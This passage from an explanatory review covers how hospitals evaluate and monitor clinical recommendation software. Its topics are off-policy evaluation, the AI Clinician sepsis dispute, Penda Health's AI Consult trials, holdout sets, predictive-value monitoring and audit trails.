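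Analysts often cap large weights and divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. In the original example, capping the weights at 3 makes the estimated death rate steadier but less accurate. The effective sample size rises from 640 to 839, and the estimate moves from 17.5% to 20.6%.

A large effective sample size can also be misleading. When nobody recorded severity, every treated patient had the same weight, so the effective sample size was the full 1,000, but the estimate was wrong.

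Gutman and colleagues recommend checking overlap before estimating any benefit. If a model can predict perfectly who gets the drug, with an AUC of 1, then similar patients probably never got different treatments, and the records cannot show which treatment is better. They propose that software make no recommendation for patients whose propensities are close to 0 or 1, arguing that doctors rarely need advice about such patients because they almost always treat them the same way. This precaution is sensible, but it does not correct mistakes that all doctors share. In the ECMO example, the software would make no recommendation for the patients whom the hospital always refused.

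### Combining two models

A second approach is to fit a model that predicts each patient's outcome under each treatment, then average the predictions under the new policy. Doubly robust estimation combines this with weighting:

V(π) = (1/*n*) × Σ [ *m*(*Xᵢ*, π) + *wᵢ* × (*Yᵢ* − *m*(*Xᵢ*, *Aᵢ*)) ].

Here *m* is the predicted outcome and *wᵢ* is the weight from step 3. The second part corrects the predictions using the patients' actual outcomes. The estimate is right in large samples if either the propensities or the outcome predictions are right.

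Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts a 25% risk of death for every treated patient. Among treated patients, 40 more severe patients and 40 fewer mild patients died than it predicted. With the correct weights, 1.25 for severe patients and 5 for mild ones, the correction is (40 × 1.25 − 40 × 5) / 2,000, or −7.5 percentage points. This lowers the estimated death rate for treating everyone from 25% to 17.5%.

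| Propensities | Predicted deaths with the drug | Estimated deaths if everyone took it |
|---|---|---|
| Right (0.8 and 0.2) | Wrong (25% for everyone) | 17.5% |
| Wrong (0.5 for everyone) | Right (30% and 5%) | 17.5% |
| Wrong (0.5 for everyone) | Wrong (25% for everyone) | 25% |

The bottom row applies when an analyst has no data on severity, because both models need those data. Doubly robust estimation protects against fitting one model badly, but not against a missing confounder such as severity.

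### Emulating a trial

Many errors come from an unclear question rather than from the statistics. In target trial emulation, researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would ideally run, including who is eligible, which treatments they compare, when follow-up starts and what outcome they measure. They then apply it to the records as closely as they can.

For example, suppose 1,000 patients enter hospital and 100 die on the first day. On the second day, doctors give half of the 900 survivors a drug that has no effect, and 10% of each half later die. An analyst who counts deaths from admission finds 45 among 450 treated patients (10%) and 145 among 550 untreated patients (26%). A trial would enrol only patients alive at the time of the treatment decision. Starting follow-up on the second day applies the same rule and gives 10% in both groups.

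Gutman and colleagues adapt this idea to recommendation software. Their protocol also states who will see the advice, when they will see it, and what information will be available by then. They look for a single decision with few options, an outcome clinicians consider important, and no clear guideline. If doctors all follow a guideline, similar patients get the same treatment, so there is no overlap between treatment groups. Their example is how much diuretic to give patients with heart failure who develop kidney injury in hospital. Doctors there have to choose between removing excess fluid and protecting the blood supply to the organs.

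They also suggest testing the method on real patients and treatments with invented outcomes. The analyst then knows the best policy and can check whether the method finds it. This test can reveal that a hospital has too few patients, but not that it failed to record a confounder.

### Long series of decisions

In intensive care, a policy may make a new recommendation every few hours. The patient's weight is then the product of the weights for all the decisions. If the policy is deterministic, a single mismatch between its recommendation and the recorded treatment reduces that weight to zero.

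Suppose a policy makes 18 decisions, one every four hours for three days. If doctors have a 90% chance of agreeing with it each time, independently of earlier choices, about 1,500 of 10,000 patients get the recommended treatment throughout. At 80% the number falls to about 180, and at 50% there would probably be none. Errors in the propensities also multiply, so estimating each one 5% too low makes a patient's final weight about 2.5 times too large.

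Researchers often use weighted importance sampling, which divides the weighted total of outcomes by the sum of the weights. This makes the estimate less erratic but adds some bias, which shrinks as the number of patients grows. More patients do not help, however, if the sickest ones never get the treatment the new policy would choose for them.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, software that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on intensive care records from Boston, divided into four-hour steps, with 100 points for survival and −100 for death. Using records of 79,073 stays at 128 other hospitals, they estimated a score of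 56.9 for the doctors' decisions and 84.5 for the software's policy.

On that scale, the difference means roughly a fall in mortality from 22% to 8%. A gain that large is hard to believe when, according to the paper itself, attempts to develop new treatments for the disease had failed for 10 to 15 years.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the 500 versions of the model built by the AI Clinician team, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors also scored higher than the doctors.

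An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are stable, and 5% of them die with or without treatment. The other 500 are critically ill, and 40% of them die with treatment and 90% without it. Doctors treat all the critically ill patients and 100 of the stable ones. An analyst evaluating a policy of treating nobody can use only the 400 untreated patients, who are all stable, so weighted importance sampling gives an estimated death rate of 5%. The actual death rate under the doctors' decisions is 22.5%, and it would be 47.5% if nobody were treated.

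Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) gave much the same explanation in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They denied that the bias undermined their result, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave and so cannot simply be favouring patients who needed no drugs. But even a policy that recommends treatment can produce the bias if it departs from the doctors' choices mainly in the patients most likely to die, since those deaths then count for little. Jeter and colleagues also made this objection. Komorowski and colleagues accept that "little inference can be drawn" where the two policies differ, and those are the cases in which the software might improve care.

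The reply also reports that in 513 of the model's 750 patient states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the recommended one. This was meant to reassure readers, but a propensity of 5% already gives a single decision a weight of 20, and in almost a third of the states the share of matching decisions was 5% or lower. Another check, a simulation of the doctors' policy, reproduced the real mortality of 22.5% almost exactly. This is good evidence that the model describes past care, but weak evidence about treatments that doctors seldom gave.

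Some of the criticism of the AI Clinician went too far. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They described one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that this was a different model, trained on a small part of the data, and that one patient was weak evidence. They also said the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment.

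### The vasopressin study

The question was simpler in OVISS, the vasopressin study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, because its model decided only when to start one drug. In the outside hospitals, the model would have started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for the doctors. Under weighted importance sampling, the model's decisions scored an estimated 31 points more per patient than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). In the 628 patients held back from the original California data, the estimated difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129).

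Those points are hard to translate into benefits for patients. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a clinician's review of the study, lists the rewards as −20 for death, +1 for each hour survived and smaller bonuses for improvements such as a lower norepinephrine dose. Ignoring the bonuses, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours and one who dies there after 44 hours both score 24. Preventing a death avoids a penalty of only 20 points, so a difference of 31 must come partly from the hourly rewards.

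The rule's recommendations also had limited overlap with what doctors did. The rule recommended vasopressin far more often than doctors gave it, so at least 5,698 of the 10,217 outside patients never got vasopressin even though the rule would have recommended it. The Bottom Line notes that the researchers capped extreme weights in their mortality analysis and asks how many they had to cap, since capping can introduce bias.

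That mortality analysis is easier to interpret, and its main result was the odds ratio of 0.81 discussed earlier. The result was weaker in some checks. In the Pittsburgh data, adjusting for differences between hospitals and intensive care units gave 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). Training the model to put somewhat less weight on distant rewards gave 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). Both intervals include an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

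*ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) compares the estimate with randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which together give a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, the trials' ratio implies a death rate of 38%, while the estimated odds ratio of 0.81 implies about 35%. The larger benefit could come from better timing, since the trials did not test this rule, or from the confounding described earlier.

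Murray and colleagues also think the study compared the software with rules that were too easy to beat. The software did better than simple rules such as starting vasopressin only when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, but they would have preferred a threshold of 2 mmol/L, which is closer to current advice on starting early. A simple rule that did as well as the software would be easier to test and use. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, still describes the best time to start vasopressin as uncertain.

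### Reconstructing the software's own choices

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) describes a small pilot of a chatbot that answers questions about data from wearable devices. The software did not store the probabilities of its own choices. Ozolcer and Bae wanted to know whether the chatbot should always use a tool, such as a web search or a program that draws a chart, or never use one.

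The data came from seven students, who had 23 sessions and rated 280 of the chatbot's 350 replies. Nobody had logged the probability of each choice, so the researchers fitted a model to estimate it. For tool use, the estimates had an average calibration error of about 16 percentage points. An error of that size could turn a true probability of 0.30 into an estimate of 0.14, which would raise the inverse-probability weight from 3.3 to 7.1.

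Always using a tool had the highest total score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. The intervals overlap, and the ranking depends on how the score's two components are weighted. Never using a tool did slightly better on each component, satisfaction and a mix of tool success and engagement, but the total favoured tools because the weights varied with each user's health literacy.

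Ozolcer and Bae also report that constant tool use would harm people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. But they divided seven people into four groups, so at least one group had no more than one member. Separate results for each group would be useful, but this pilot is far too small to provide them. They also measured ratings and whether the tools worked, not health.

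### Monitoring a model that changes care

Weighting can also help a hospital monitor a model already in use. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) consider a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Clinicians can respond to a high score by booking a follow-up appointment. The hospital wants to track the positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who are readmitted) and the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who are not).

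Because follow-up prevents some readmissions, the hospital might evaluate the model only on patients who had no follow-up, but this can still mislead if clinicians book follow-up mostly for higher-risk patients. Suppose the model flags 100 patients. Without follow-up, half have a 60% risk of readmission and half have a 20% risk, so the true positive predictive value is 40%. Clinicians book follow-up for 40 of the higher-risk patients and 10 of the others. The remaining 50 patients have 6 + 8 = 14 readmissions, or 28%, so the model seems to have got worse. Dividing each group's readmissions by its propensity for no follow-up gives 6 / 0.2 + 8 / 0.8 = 40 readmissions per 100 patients, which matches the true value. Among unflagged patients, the same selection makes the negative predictive value look too high.

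Feng and colleagues compare three criteria for deciding that a model has become unsafe:

| The model passes if | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Its average predictive values stay above set limits | Easy to understand | Can miss a decline in one group |
| Its predictive values stay above set limits in each chosen group | Can catch a decline in one of those groups | Needs more data, and the groups have to be chosen well |
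| Its predicted risks are not too extreme for any kind of patient | Needs no propensity weights | Harder to interpret, and a problem in a tiny group can set it off |

A hospital can check each criterion with ordinary records or with data from patients whose follow-up it assigned at random. If it uses ordinary records, it must assume that no unrecorded factor affects both follow-up and readmission. For the first two criteria, the hospital must also spend a period after installation learning how clinicians respond to the scores before it can start monitoring.

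The researchers simulated a sudden decline in the model after 500 patients. Each method kept a running total of the model's shortfalls and raised an alarm when the total passed a limit, which the researchers set to give a 10% probability of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. The naive method, which ignored the effect of follow-up decisions, was fastest when the decline affected everyone and among the slowest in some other cases. It was fast partly because the observed positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began using the model. A hospital using this method could therefore get an alarm when nothing was wrong.

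Among the methods that corrected for this, the third criterion consistently detected the decline best, especially when the decline was small or affected few patients. Randomised data sped up detection only when the decline affected predictions for patients with follow-up, who were less common in the ordinary records. Randomisation slowed detection when the decline affected predictions for patients without follow-up, because it left fewer of them. The researchers consider the third criterion with ordinary records a reasonable choice for this model, which seems right only if the records include most of clinicians' reasons for booking follow-up.

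*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) relaxes that condition by showing that a hospital can monitor a model using only untreated patients if the bias from selecting them stays constant. For example, untreated patients with a given score might always have a readmission rate five percentage points below the rate that everyone with that score would have without treatment. If the rate among untreated patients rises from 25% to 35%, the rate for everyone without treatment has also risen by 10 points. The assumption fails if clinicians grow to trust the model more and select patients differently. Too much trust can also delay detection of a change, because few high-risk patients then go untreated.

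### What the record can establish without randomisation

Off-policy evaluation is most convincing for a single decision when doctors differ in what they choose and record their main reasons. The emulated trial of empagliflozin agreed with a real one, which shows that routine records can give a sound answer under these conditions. For longer treatments, the method is better suited to choosing which policies to test in a trial, and a small effective sample size is a good reason to draw no conclusion.

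The method still needs overlap and assumes the records contain every important confounder. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, says this assumption "is rarely true" for sepsis models and treats the models' recommendations as hypotheses.

Even a correct policy value describes only what would happen if doctors followed every recommendation. In the 2,000-patient example, treating everyone would save 60 lives, 40 among mild cases and 20 among severe ones. If doctors accepted the advice for mild cases but kept withholding the drug from the same severe cases as before, the advice would save 40. Records from before the software arrived cannot show how doctors will respond to it.

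## Withholding or randomising recommendations to get comparable patients

A hospital can find out how doctors respond to advice, and whether patients benefit, by randomly choosing who gets it. This prevents confounding even by factors that nobody recorded.

### Four designs

| What the hospital assigns at random | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, to advice or no advice | Does showing the advice help the patient? | Doctors may apply what the software teaches them to patients in the other group |
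| Clinicians, wards or clinics, to having the system or not | Does having the system help, including through what staff learn from it? | Needs more patients, and the groups may differ from the start |
| Patients, to one of two acceptable treatments | Which treatment works better? | Doesn't show whether the software helps |
| A standing holdout set, which goes without advice for as long as the system is in use | How do patients fare without the system now, and what should the next version learn? | Some patients always go without |

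In the earlier blood-pressure example, the first design would measure the 2 mmHg drop in average pressure from displaying the advice, while the third would measure the 8 mmHg drop from the drug in those who took it.

The third design is suitable only when doctors would accept either treatment. The software in the fictional feedback record did something similar when it scored amlodipine and losartan almost equally and picked one at random. Doctors can still override the choice, so a fair comparison groups patients by the drug the software recommended, regardless of which drug they took. Joshi and colleagues suggest that micro-randomisation, which repeats such random choices for the same patient, may be needed to keep improving systems in use.

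They also recommend silent trials, in which the software runs but nobody treating the patient sees its output. One such trial found that a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants had become less accurate because the new patients differed in age, proportion of left and right kidneys, and data format. A silent trial can test predictions this way, but it cannot show how the advice affects patients.

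Assigning clinicians instead of patients has a price. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. The Kenyan trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a factor of 1.5, which implies a correlation of only 0.006. With the same correlation within whole clinics of 600 patients, the factor would have been about 4.4.

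### Rapid trials at NYU Langone

In January 2018, NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, began routinely running small randomised tests. Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones (2019), in *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing*, report that the programme completed ten projects in its first year and cost less than $350,000 annually. The projects tested alerts, letters and telephone calls. Staff had been making about 19,000 calls a year to patients who had left hospital, and one project showed that these calls made no difference to readmissions.

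The first project compared two versions of an alert reminding nurses to order flu vaccinations. The team randomised patients but soon found that nearly every nurse had seen both versions. For the next alert, which prompted doctors to help patients stop smoking, the team randomised whole practices. The version that mentioned billing seemed to work best, and Horwitz and colleagues estimated that using it everywhere would lead to 1,842 more prescriptions a year.

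A later analysis casts doubt on that result. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) found that the practices assigned the billing message had accepted the old alert 26% of the time, compared with 21% in the other two groups. After the team allowed for differences between practices, no version had a significantly higher acceptance rate. Acceptance included counselling and referrals as well as prescriptions, so the two analyses don't directly contradict each other. But a few dozen practices can easily differ by chance, so a hospital that randomises them should measure how they performed beforehand.

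The programme has also tested treatment advice. In a trial by the NYU Rapid RCT Lab, 29.6% of heart-failure patients whose doctors saw an alert got a new prescription for the recommended type of drug. The figure was 15.6% when doctors got a message instead and 11.7% with usual care. The trial is good evidence that the alert changed prescribing, but it does not show how the patients fared.

### What raters found at Penda Health, and what happened to patients

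Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has twice tested how its software, AI Consult, affects patient outcomes. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red warning before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test, in which Penda gave the software to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The second test was the randomised trial described earlier, which enrolled patients between April and July 2025.

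| | First study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 106 clinicians, 39,849 visits | 103 clinicians, 9,691 patients |
| Raters' findings with the software | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 74% higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis, 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan |
| Poor outcomes, with and without the software | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better after eight days | 2.2% and 2.0% treatment failure within 14 days |
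| Patients with no recorded outcome | About 60% | About 1% |

Raters in both studies clearly preferred the care given with the software, but neither study found a statistically significant difference in patient outcomes. The trial's result is more trustworthy because its research assistants kept calling until they reached nearly everyone.

In the trial's raw figures, treatment failed slightly more often when clinicians had the software, but after adjustment it failed less often. The uneven spread of patients across clinics probably explains at least part of this difference. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients treated with the software and 9% of the others, so differences between clinics could distort the raw comparison. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the software, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the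 trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a reduction of five per 1,000.

The raters may also have been right about the errors. In the first study, the software prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 14 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, the software prevented about five failures per 1,000 visits, which matches the trial's estimate. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even when the treatment is wrong.

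Another possibility is that the software improved the notes more than the care. The raters saw only the notes, and by the end of the first study clinicians with the software were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. The 108 physicians who rated those visits agreed only modestly on which contained errors. Their ratings showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors, while ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model showed a 22% reduction. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that AI raters could favour notes written with AI help. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff were among the researchers. The Gates Foundation funded the trial.

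Patients' behaviour was no better as a measure. In the first study, patients given drugs that raters thought inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate drugs (12.3%), presumably because they had got the medicine they wanted. Training the software to keep patients from going elsewhere might therefore teach it to overprescribe.

Clinicians who use the software sometimes view it more favourably. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with her decision to refer him. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The software may well have helped that child, and the trial had too few serious events to rule out occasional benefits of this kind. Both studies used a model that has since been superseded, so their results are limited evidence of what a current one would achieve.

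### Holdout sets and their size

A system in use needs new training data even after a trial ends, because patients and treatments keep changing. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping a holdout set of patients. Nobody calculates a risk score for these patients, and developers fit the next version to their outcomes. At clinic A in the earlier example, naive retraining moved the score for one type of patient from 0.50 to 0.36. If the clinic instead held out 1,000 such patients, they would go untreated because they had no score, about 500 would have the event, and the new score would stay at 0.50.

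As with the readmission model, patients who got a score but no treatment are not a substitute, because clinicians chose whom to leave untreated.

A small holdout set produces an inaccurate model, while a large one deprives more people of advice. If *N* is the number of patients and *n* the number held out, the total cost is

*k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*),

where *k*₁ is the cost to each held-out patient and *k*₂(*n*) is the cost to each of the others, who get advice from a model trained on *n* people. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, going without advice costs 1 per patient, and errors in the model cost each of the others 25/*n*:

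| Held out | Cost to them | Cost to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 × 0.25 = 2,475 | 2,575 |
| 200 | 200 | 9,800 × 0.125 = 1,225 | 1,425 |
| 500 | 500 | 9,500 × 0.05 = 475 | 975 |
| 800 | 800 | 9,200 × 0.03125 ≈ 288 | 1,088 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 × 0.0125 = 100 | 2,100 |

The best size for the holdout set is 500 patients, the square root of 25 × 10,000. Holding out 300 too many adds 113 to the total, while holding out 300 too few adds 450, so it is safer to hold out too many. With four times as many patients in the population, the best size would only double, to 1,000, and the holdout set's share of the population would fall from 5% to 2.5%.

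Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the method to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors can use a score called ASPRE to decide which women should take aspirin to prevent it. In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score updated every five years, the best holdout set was about 10,271 of 400,000 women, with 8,172 expected cases. A second calculation gave 13,313 women and 8,164 expected cases, so the exact size matters little.

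The paper's figures imply roughly 15 to 30 extra cases among the women held out. The figures are only illustrative, because the score's improvement with more training had to be estimated from synthetic data. The paper's formula also appears to leave women who take aspirin with 37% of their original risk, although the trial it cites found 63%.

Even a perfect score would leave some harm. The excess harm beyond that comes from patients who go without advice, errors from training on a limited sample, and changes in risk between updates. The main theorem shows that the harm from all three sources can be kept from growing faster than *N* to the power 2/3, where *N* is the number of patients, if the hospital enlarges the holdout set and updates the model more often as *N* grows. With eight times as many patients, the hospital would hold out twice as many each time and update twice as often. The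 total excess harm would be four times as high, so the excess harm per patient would halve. If the hospital never updates the model or uses naive retraining, the total excess harm grows at least in proportion to *N*.

The proof assumes that risks change gradually, that the model's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and that harm is proportional to that error. It also assumes that held-out patients get the care they would have had without the software, which may not happen if clinicians learn from it. At Penda, the share of visits in which the software's first check raised a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the warnings, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Held-out patients treated by clinicians who had learned from the warnings would benefit too. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest treating such lasting changes as part of the natural change in care,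 or assigning separate clinicians to the holdout set.

### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

A hospital may want to know whether its predictions affect outcomes before it withholds them from a holdout set of patients. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) presents a test for this. Researchers assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, then compare the outcomes of the two groups. A significant difference means that the predictions affected the outcomes.

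They estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*p*₀ + *p*₁) − (*p*₀ + *p*₁)²] / [2(*p*₀ − *p*₁)²],

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the event rates after each prediction. For rates of 40% and 20%, this gives about 40 cases per group, and for 10% and 9% it gives about 6,600. These numbers are too low for planning a study, because at that size the expected result only just reaches significance and the test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many.

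In simulations based on six ordinary datasets, the test reliably found strong effects and missed weak ones. No existing dataset was designed to study the problem, so the researchers also used records from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but there was no sign of an effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The test can therefore work on real records, though an item's position on a page is not really a prediction.

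Few hospitals could ethically give doctors random predictions about sick patients. A milder version would randomise whether doctors see the model's real prediction. A holdout set already does this, so a hospital that keeps one can run the test without a separate experiment. However, a negative result could hide real effects. If a warning saved ten patients of one kind and harmed ten of another, the overall rates would match and the test would find no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge this limitation, and also that outcomes may take a long time to arrive.

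### The case for withholding advice

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call it "an ethical imperative to consider" a holdout set. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. Risks change, so a model that nobody updates becomes less accurate.
2. A useful model changes care, so the outcomes of patients who had its advice do not reveal their risk without it.
3. Without a holdout set, every future patient therefore gets worse advice.
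4. A holdout set confines most of the cost to its members and, in a large population, makes the total smaller.
5. A hospital should choose the policy with the least total harm.
6. The hospital should therefore withhold advice from some patients.

The second step is the weakest technically. A hospital that records treatments and the reasons for them can sometimes estimate the missing risk, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that other methods may cost less when records are detailed or risks are stable. The fourth step depends on the number of patients. With only 100 patients in the constructed case, the total cost would be 100 if nobody received advice, and the best policy would reduce it to 75 by holding out 50 patients. A small clinic would do better to share a holdout set with others.

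People are most likely to dispute the fifth step, because it lets gains to some patients outweigh a loss to another. One reply is that the draw is fair and everyone who gets advice benefits from those held out before them. In the 10,000-patient case, each person's expected loss before the draw is about 0.1, compared with 1 if nobody had advice. This reply is persuasive when the loss is small. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues themselves say the argument fails where it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, and they consider holdout sets easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay.

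The most serious objection to withholding recommendations is that it can mean **denying patients a proven benefit**. During the first Penda study, the software also ran for clinicians in the comparison group, but they could not see its warnings. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing one of these clinicians, and the software had raised several red warnings. Nobody knew at the time whether the software helped patients overall, and an infant in the other group died despite red warnings, which the clinician may not have seen. Still, a hospital could show clinicians the most urgent warnings for every patient. This would make the holdout set safer, but the hospital could no longer use it to measure the effect of those warnings.

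Most recommendation software has not been proven to benefit patients. Leora Horwitz, who leads the NYU programme, told NYU Langone Health that the programme's tests do not deprive patients of effective interventions. The programme also favours testing services too scarce for everyone to receive. For example, community health workers were enrolling only 7% of eligible patients, and choosing those patients at random left the number unchanged. Software has no such shortage, so scarcity can justify randomising which patients a nurse follows up after a warning, but not which patients get the warning. When Austrian and colleagues became convinced that a redesigned flu alert was better, they stopped randomising and gave it to everyone. A hospital with good evidence that its software's advice prevents deaths should also provide it for every patient, and could then compare the current version with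 a new one instead of with no advice.

**Consent** is harder to settle. NYU doesn't let patients or clinicians opt out of its tests, which its ethics board classes as quality improvement, and *Bridging the Gap*, a recent NYU study of screening reminders, did not seek patients' consent. But Horwitz and colleagues limit this approach to low-risk ways of promoting accepted care, and say that testing whether a clinical intervention is safe or effective requires a clinical trial. Withholding treatment advice seems closer to testing a clinical intervention. Asking for consent is practical, at least in a trial, since 97% of eligible patients at Penda agreed to take part. For a holdout set that lasts for years, a clear notice and a right to opt out might be a reasonable compromise if the risk is low.

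Clinicians may also lose trust in software that gives them advice about one patient but not the next. Austrian and colleagues had to give repeated presentations before hospital leaders accepted that different clinicians would see different versions of an alert. Assigning the software by clinician avoids the inconsistency between patients, but a standing holdout set would then leave some clinicians without the software for years unless the hospital rotated them. Clinicians who rotated into the holdout set would still apply what they had learned from the software.

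## What auditors, clinicians and patients need to be able to see

Even if a hospital keeps a holdout set or corrects its records for the influence of earlier advice, outsiders can't verify its results without an audit trail, which is a dated record of what the system did, how people responded and who changed the system. Auditors use the trail to reconstruct a single patient's case, usually after something has gone wrong, and to check whether the system as a whole improves as it learns from outcomes. These two tasks require different entries.

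### Reconstructing one patient's case

An investigator needs the feedback record to include the system version in use, the inputs, the advice shown and the clinician's response. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a medico-legal review, recommends noting any departures that matter for safety, but noting the clinician's interpretation only when the advice materially affected care. The aim is "reconstructability, not indiscriminate defensive documentation". Such a record may be enough to investigate an incident, but an analyst could not use it to work out how often clinicians ignored the advice.

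The final decision alone shows little about what the advice contributed. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of software for grading prostate biopsies, recommends recording whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the software's output, and why. Without that record, an auditor can't distinguish a pathologist who had already reached the same diagnosis from one who deferred to the software. For a treatment, the equivalent would be recording what the doctor planned before seeing the advice, which is probably worth the extra time only for serious decisions.

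*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* advises hospitals to keep their own record of which version is deployed, even if the vendor supplies the documentation and updates. But a version number is of limited use unless someone can still run that version on the old inputs and check whether it gives the same advice.

### Checking whether feedback improves the system

An auditor could reconstruct a hundred cases perfectly and still not know whether version 4 is better than version 3. That requires entries about the training data and the updates:

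| Entry | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Source of each training label | Whether "recovered" came from a telephone call, a billing code, a doctor's opinion or an AI judge |
| Flag on data gathered under earlier versions | Whether the new model learned from outcomes that the old one influenced |
| Reason for each update, and who approved it | Whether staff found the cause of a problem before retraining |
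| Thresholds set in advance | Whether the hospital moved the limit after seeing the results |
| Results by patient group | Whether a good average hides a decline |
| Test data never used for tuning | Whether the model improved or the developers fitted it to the test |

The legal scholar Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that regular error reporting doesn't cover worse performance in specific groups, so hospitals may never learn of it unless they look.

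Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose turning the advance thresholds into statistical tests. If *M*₀ is the model's performance before deployment and *M*₁ its performance afterwards, the hospital chooses the largest fall it would tolerate, τ, and tests whether

*M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ.

Another test checks whether *M*₁ has dropped below a fixed minimum. Dolin and colleagues also caution that continual updating leaves auditors with no stable version of the model to test and makes it hard to trace a failure to its cause.

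### An invented audit

A hospital treats 2,000 stroke patients a year, 200 of whom have had an earlier stroke. All of them used to get intensive rehabilitation. The hospital then installs software that predicts each patient's chance of walking unaided after 90 days and recommends intensive rehabilitation if the chance is at least 30%. After a year, the developer retrains it. These are the yearly results for the patients with an earlier stroke:

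| | Before the software | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of walking | None | 28% | 23% |
| Walked, with intensive rehabilitation | 70 of 200 (35%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Walked, without it | None | 32 of 160 (20%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |
| Walked, all | 70 of 200 (35%) | 46 of 200 (23%) | 43 of 200 (21.5%) |

The hospital's own monitoring suggests that retraining worked, because the gap between predicted and actual outcomes shrank from 5 percentage points to 1.5. Individual cases look fine too. A typical patient had a predicted 23% chance of walking again, was not given intensive rehabilitation, in line with the software's advice, and did not walk again.

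The auditor first looks at the results by patient group. Among all 2,000 patients, the share who walked fell only from 57.5% to about 56%, but among those with an earlier stroke it fell from 35% to 21.5%. The treatment entries show that most of this group stopped getting intensive rehabilitation when the software arrived.

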